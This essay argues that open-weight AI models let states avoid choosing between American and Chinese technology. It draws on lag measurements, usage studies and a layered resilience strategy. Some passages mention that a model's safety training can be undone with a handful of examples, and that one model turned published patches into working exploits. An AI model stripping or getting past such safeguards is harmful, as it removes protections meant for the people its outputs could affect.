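Huntington wrote in 1993 that violence between Ukrainians and Russians should be unlikely "if civilization is what counts". One case cannot refute a theory about the whole world, but the later war in Ukraine is evidence against this one, because Huntington chose the example himself and made a testable prediction about it.

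Huntington held that only a better paradigm can defeat a paradigm. By that standard, the membership lists are limited evidence against his. The alliance rule is as simple as his and fits the lists slightly better, but it works only for states that joined a group, and its results depend on how one treats an old treaty.

### Scientists and diplomats

A 2026 study of polarisation in AI research finds India, Singapore and South Korea converging on China, although all three belong to Pax Silica. They also signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, promising to protect sensitive technology against "undue access".

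Huntington might explain Singapore and South Korea by their cultural kinship with China, since he counted both as Sinic. That explanation fails for India, which has a different religious tradition, a disputed border with China and a ban on TikTok. A simpler explanation is that China produces more AI papers than any other country, and researchers turn to the places producing the most work. They usually do so without consulting their government, and much of what they need is published openly.

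For now, a country's scientists can work more closely with China while its diplomats sign agreements with Washington, so counting signatures leaves out the scientific ties. This difference may not last, because governments can restrict research through visas and grant conditions. If American officials treat joint papers with Chinese researchers as technology transfer, Indian and Korean universities may face the kind of choice that G42 faced over Huawei.

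## How open-weight models let states avoid the choice

Much of the Chinese work that Indian and South Korean researchers use is free to download, including some whole AI models. Governments can download these models too, without signing a declaration, applying for a licence or telling anyone. A state that does so can have capable AI without isolating itself, joining the Americans or building a rival industry. How far this lets it avoid Huntington's three responses depends on how good the models are and what else the state needs to use them.

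### What a copy of the weights provides

A state with its own copy of a model's weights can run the model on its own computers, where no foreign company can see its questions or end the service. It can also fine-tune the model on local data, and nobody can take the copy back. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that open weights give a government more control than a contract does, because a supplier can change its policy or run out of money. His argument is about the US government, but it is stronger for governments that have no AI companies of their own to regulate.

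Adapting a model is fairly cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski think fine-tuning one for a national language costs less than $10 million. Some useful models are small enough to run without a data centre. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the handset, even without a phone signal.

The largest models need much more hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. That is few by the standards of American policy, since the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries about 50,000 H100s. But 64 chips can serve only a limited number of users, and a government that wants the model in every ministry and hospital will need far more. *The Open-Weight Paradox*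 (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the kind of chip that AI needs. Countries without such chips have to use smaller models, though these improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's earlier performance within a year.

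A state also needs engineers who can install a model, test it and keep it secure, and many of them could earn more abroad.

Having a model's weights does not enable a state to produce the next version. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Gomes points out that a country's ability to run somebody else's model does not mean it knows how to train one. To get a better model, it has to wait until a developer publishes one.

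### How far open models lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since reached 368.

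The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that refuses to use Chinese models therefore falls about three months further behind, which is a modest disadvantage if it distrusts them.

Raschka could only count models that companies had released, so open models are probably further behind the best AI that exists than the count suggests. A lag in days also doesn't show how much worse a model is. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first five months of 2026 and a gap of 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

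Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an Epoch AI index of cyber capabilities. The best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, reports tests of slightly older models. It found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

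Woodward and Rogoyski describe such a gap in British and American government tests of Kimi K3. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. A defender who rents one of those models with its safeguards on may find that it refuses part of the work, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

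The measured lag also depends on the test. In *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that used 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. A ministry's own problems are more like the secret questions, so it should probably expect a longer lag than the headline figures.

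Whether the gap between open and closed models matters depends on the task. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, judged in September 2026 that both kinds could do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that open models become able to do longer tasks about four months after closed ones. A tax office translating letters would hardly notice the delay, but a team protecting a power grid from attackers who use newer models might.

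### Two studies of who uses open models

If states and their citizens use open models to escape American control, they should turn to them when that control tightens. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for this shift on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies users make of someone else's repository (project folder), in the five weeks before and after four American policy events. These were the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories.

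Around these events, users associated with China made 0.143 more copies per week of each repository related to language models, while users associated with the United States made 0.012 more. The Chinese rise is twelve times as large but still small, at one extra copy of each repository every seven weeks. Jin and colleagues also tracked repositories unrelated to language models, to allow for general changes in how people used the site.

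"Associated with China" describes the people who made the copies, whose location the study guessed from the time of day. It assigned every copy made before 18:00 UTC, the time zone GitHub uses, to China and every later one to the United States. The Chinese group therefore covers three-quarters of the day, including the whole European and Indian working day and most of the American morning. If the extra copying had been spread evenly round the clock, the Chinese figure would have been three times the American one. It was twelve times as large, so the time split alone doesn't explain the result, but Europeans and Indians may account for some of it.

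The study cannot show that the American measures caused the rise, and describes the pattern only as consistent with a response to policy. Other events in the same weeks may have contributed. For example, DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and many programmers would have wanted to look at it regardless of American policy.

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, studied scientists instead. He searched the full text of 21 million articles for the names of AI models and trained software to tell whether the authors had used a model or only mentioned it. This produced 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. He focused on papers that used only one family of models, because a researcher who compares ten models has not really chosen among them.

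In the first half of 2026, 44 per cent of these single-family papers used an open model. Of those open models, 61 per cent were Chinese, mostly Alibaba's Qwen, so about 27 per cent of single-family papers used a Chinese open model. OpenAI's GPT models still appeared in 44 per cent of single-family papers.

Researchers at Chinese institutions accounted for much of the use. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated how likely different groups were to choose each kind of open model in 2026:

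| Authors of the paper | Chinese open model | Other open model |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one at a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Chinese scientists didn't choose Meta's Llama or France's Mistral more often than others did, so openness alone doesn't explain why they preferred Qwen. Dunivin can't identify the reason. Qwen may have been better at Chinese, cheaper, easier to reach from China or the model their university supported. About a quarter of the papers also lacked usable information about where their authors worked.

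The figure for authors without a link to China is more relevant to other governments. Chinese models' share of these papers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2023 to about 9 per cent three years later. That is quick, but most researchers outside China still use other models.

Jin and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, which seems to contradict Dunivin. But they counted models named in titles and abstracts, and a paper may name Qwen there only because it tested Qwen against other models. Dunivin's figures are better evidence of which models people choose to work with. Neither study examined government decisions, so neither can show that any state adopted open models to avoid taking sides.

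### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a reason to doubt that a state relying on models several months old must fall behind economically. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving, have uses in many industries and lead to further inventions in each.

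Ding thinks the larger gains from such a technology come later and go to the country that spreads it most widely through its economy. A common view is instead that the country that invents it becomes more powerful by dominating a new industry and earning high profits for a while. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. In the late twentieth century, Japan did extremely well in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American firms of all kinds adopted computers faster. Ding attributes such differences largely to education, especially to how many ordinary engineers a country trains rather than how many brilliant inventors it has.

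Suppose the best AI raises output by 10 per cent wherever firms use it, and a free, open model that is some months older raises it by 8 per cent. A country that uses the older model in half of its economy would gain 4 per cent, while one that uses the best AI in a fifth of its economy would gain 2 per cent.

If Ding is right, a government that is refused the newest model loses less than it might think, and has less reason to make political concessions to get it. Woodward and Rogoyski quote a similar judgement from the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, that states will fall behind mainly by failing to deploy the AI available to them.

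The argument has limits when applied to small states. Ding's evidence is about great powers that competed over decades and had factories and universities to spread the technology through. Open weights make the model free, but a poor country may still fail to spread AI if it lacks electricity, engineers or firms that keep their records on computers. The argument would also be weaker if recursive self-improvement gave the inventor a lead that kept growing.

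### Whether Washington can still shut a country out

Huntington's scheme assumes that the dominant power can admit or exclude others. This holds for chip licences and for the models covered by the June 2026 directive, which foreigners could use only through their American developer. Published weights are different because anyone can download them. Even the AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict them, and North Korea, which can legally buy almost nothing, seems to have built its chatbot on a downloaded model.

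Exclusion therefore becomes a delay, and Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to think about how long it lasts. In his model, a developer withholds a dangerous AI system, and everyone else looks for a substitute by developing one, stealing one or waiting for a foreign company to publish one. Each group has a rate, λ, at which its members succeed, so the chance that a member has found a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

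Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers find a substitute for a withheld model at a yearly rate of 0.95, and ordinary defenders at 0.70. After one year, 61 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute, so withholding the model would hold back a larger share of defenders than of attackers. The rates are illustrative, and Commey finds that withholding can still be the better policy, for instance if publication would enable many amateur criminals. Similarly, withholding a model from states hurts those with no other way to get one, and each good open release gives every state another way.

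Washington could respond by restricting open models, and in July 2026 it was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese ones. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked officials to regulate dangerous uses instead of publication. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case that week. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

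A ban would have mainly restricted American companies, and perhaps allied ones if Washington had insisted. It could not have removed model weights already stored on servers in Kazakhstan or Indonesia. Woodward and Rogoyski nevertheless warn that an ally's American service and its Chinese fallback might both depend on American decisions, which is a greater risk for Britain than for Indonesia.

Open-weight models have thus weakened the power to exclude states, but have not removed it. States can still be denied the newest models, until open-weight models catch up, and the chips needed to run large models at scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries.

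### Whether a model brings its makers' values

Huntington's 1993 definition of band-wagoning treats joining the West and accepting its values as one act. The Emirati purchases of American chips already fit that definition poorly, and downloads of open-weight models fit it even less, because a state can download a model without negotiating with anyone who could ask for reforms. Kazakhstan has national models built on Meta's weights and another built with a Chinese company, and its government has not adopted American or Chinese values as a result.

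A good objection to this is that a language model may carry its makers' opinions in a way that a tractor or a chip does not, because it learned to produce text from material they selected. Chinese developers must follow the rule on "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. American models reflect their makers' views about religion, sex and free speech, which many governments dislike just as much.

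Some of this is easy to remove. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Gomes cites 2024 experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A government could presumably remove political refusals about as cheaply, or add its own refusals, as North Korea did with a filter.

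Subtler bias is harder to find. A model may describe a border dispute in terms that favour one side, or leave out an unwelcome fact. Officials can test for such answers, but only on subjects they think of, and they can't trace the cause because developers don't publish their training data in full. It is much less certain that such answers would change what a whole society believes, because people also learn from newspapers, schools and each other, and using Qwen for a task like sorting invoices exposes them to little Chinese political thought.

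So adopting a model brings in some of its makers' values, in small amounts and without anyone agreeing to them. If a population slowly picked up foreign opinions from a chatbot, that would be closer to the "corruption" Huntington's isolationists fear than to band-wagoning, which a country's leaders attempt on purpose.

### Whether resistance requires equal strength

Balancing, as both Huntington and Waltz describe it, requires enough strength to resist the stronger side. By that standard, nearly every country should give up on AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips, a normal size for frontier developers, costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. Isambard-AI, Britain's main public supercomputer for AI, uses about 5 megawatts.

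A government that just wants to keep its services running if Washington withdraws a model needs only another model good enough for those services and the chips to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski think this would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

AI can be compared with two older technologies, satellite navigation and strong encryption. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on satellite systems of their own. The United States also restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but researchers published the methods and programmers shared free software, so other states could get it without matching American spending. The government largely gave up the restrictions by 2000.

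Open models are more like encryption than satellites because copying them costs almost nothing. Unlike encryption, though, the best models can't run on just any computer. A state that downloads Kimi K3 avoids the cost of training it but still needs hardware that Washington may refuse to let it buy.

Having models as strong as a rival's matters more to a state in a contest than to one under pressure. A state whose models are six months behind is at a disadvantage when enemies attack its networks with the newest ones. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this, and call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". They add that many attacks still succeed because of default passwords and unpatched software, which a state can fix without a frontier model.

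A government that protects itself with an open-weight model becomes harder to coerce but leaves America's power over everyone else unchanged, so it isn't balancing in either Huntington's sense or Waltz's. It isn't necessarily hedging either, since it may have no continuing relationship with the company whose model it uses.

### Depending on the publishers

This freedom lasts only while developers keep publishing good models, which they do for their own reasons. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let companies with more chips run the model for customers Moonshot could not serve. Moonshot would have less reason to publish if Chinese factories made enough chips for it to serve everyone itself.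 American chip controls may therefore be one reason other countries get Chinese models free, and these models could become scarcer if China's chip industry succeeds.

Developers already delay some releases. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October as a paid service and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Moonshot kept the promise, but nothing obliged it to. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed that no Chinese developer had publicly given such a reason before, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The concern was reasonable, since Epoch AI later found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for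 about $1,000 each.

Beijing may also impose the restrictions on foreign access that officials have reportedly considered, even though Xi Jinping called for more open-source development at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski say an attack on Chinese interests by somebody using a Chinese model might persuade Beijing to do so.

If publication stopped, states would keep the models they had already downloaded, though these would fall further behind each month. American developers such as Amazon might go on publishing. Training a model to a given level of performance also takes less computing power over time, with the amount needed halving about every eight months. A middle-sized country, or several small ones together, could then train models that match the frontier of a few years earlier.

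Countries may also exchange dependence on America for dependence on China. Dunivin writes that as scientists move from GPT to Qwen, their dependence is "being distributed rather than dissolved". Jin and colleagues likewise think the country whose models everyone else builds on may lead in AI. Engineers who have spent years adapting Qwen will tend to choose its next version, and if Alibaba some day designed Qwen to run best on Huawei's chips, their employers might buy those chips too.

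For now, a state that uses an open-weight model depends less on its developer than it would on the operator of a hosted service or data centre. Alibaba can't switch off a copy of Qwen in Singapore, and Singapore also has a public model built on Google's weights. A government that wanted to leave Chinese models would have to spend several million dollars fine-tuning another one and accept a lag of perhaps three months. China's influence through open models will grow if American developers stop publishing their weights and no comparable alternative is available.

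### The layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski, writing from Britain, advise states without a frontier developer not to rely on any single protection. The table lists the protections they think nearly any such state can afford, with their rough cost estimates.

| What the state pays for | Rough cost | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers that run open or licensed models for government, power, water and similar services | Tens of millions of dollars to the low hundreds of millions | A foreign government or company withdrawing a model |
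| Legal control over data, and power to inspect the systems that use it | Modest | Foreigners seeing sensitive information |
| Models fine-tuned for national languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Companies neglecting a small market |
| Staff who can test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what is available |

They would then have important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and keep an open model as a fallback. The fallback should be a stored copy, because a foreign host can close a download site or a rented service as easily as a developer can withdraw a closed model. Organisations should also practise switching to it. With these measures, another withdrawal would make their work worse but would not stop it.

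The diplomatic part of the strategy is for governments to ask Washington for published criteria, advance warning and exemptions for allies, as they do when they negotiate supplies of energy or weapons. Small states can also share computers, as Europeans do with their supercomputers. None of this should take money from basic security, which Woodward and Rogoyski think protects a poor country more per pound than training a model would. They point out that the United States gives its own security agencies similar advice. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told them to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and keep control of how they run.

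The plan is sensible, and a country such as Kazakhstan or Malaysia could afford most of it, though Lesotho could afford less. Its weakest part is the negotiated guarantee. Britain has more influence in Washington than most governments, but it still lost access in June along with everyone else. A guarantee is also least reliable in the kind of crisis a state wants it for, because that is when the supplier has the strongest reasons to break it.

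The advice to use suppliers in two producing countries is also awkward, because in practice those countries are the United States and China. A ministry that paid suppliers in both would be hedging openly, and the State Department's draft letter of August 2026 warned its partners against dividing their loyalty in this way. A stored copy of a Chinese model is much less conspicuous, because it requires no contract with a Chinese company and no seat in a Chinese organisation. American officials may never learn that it exists.
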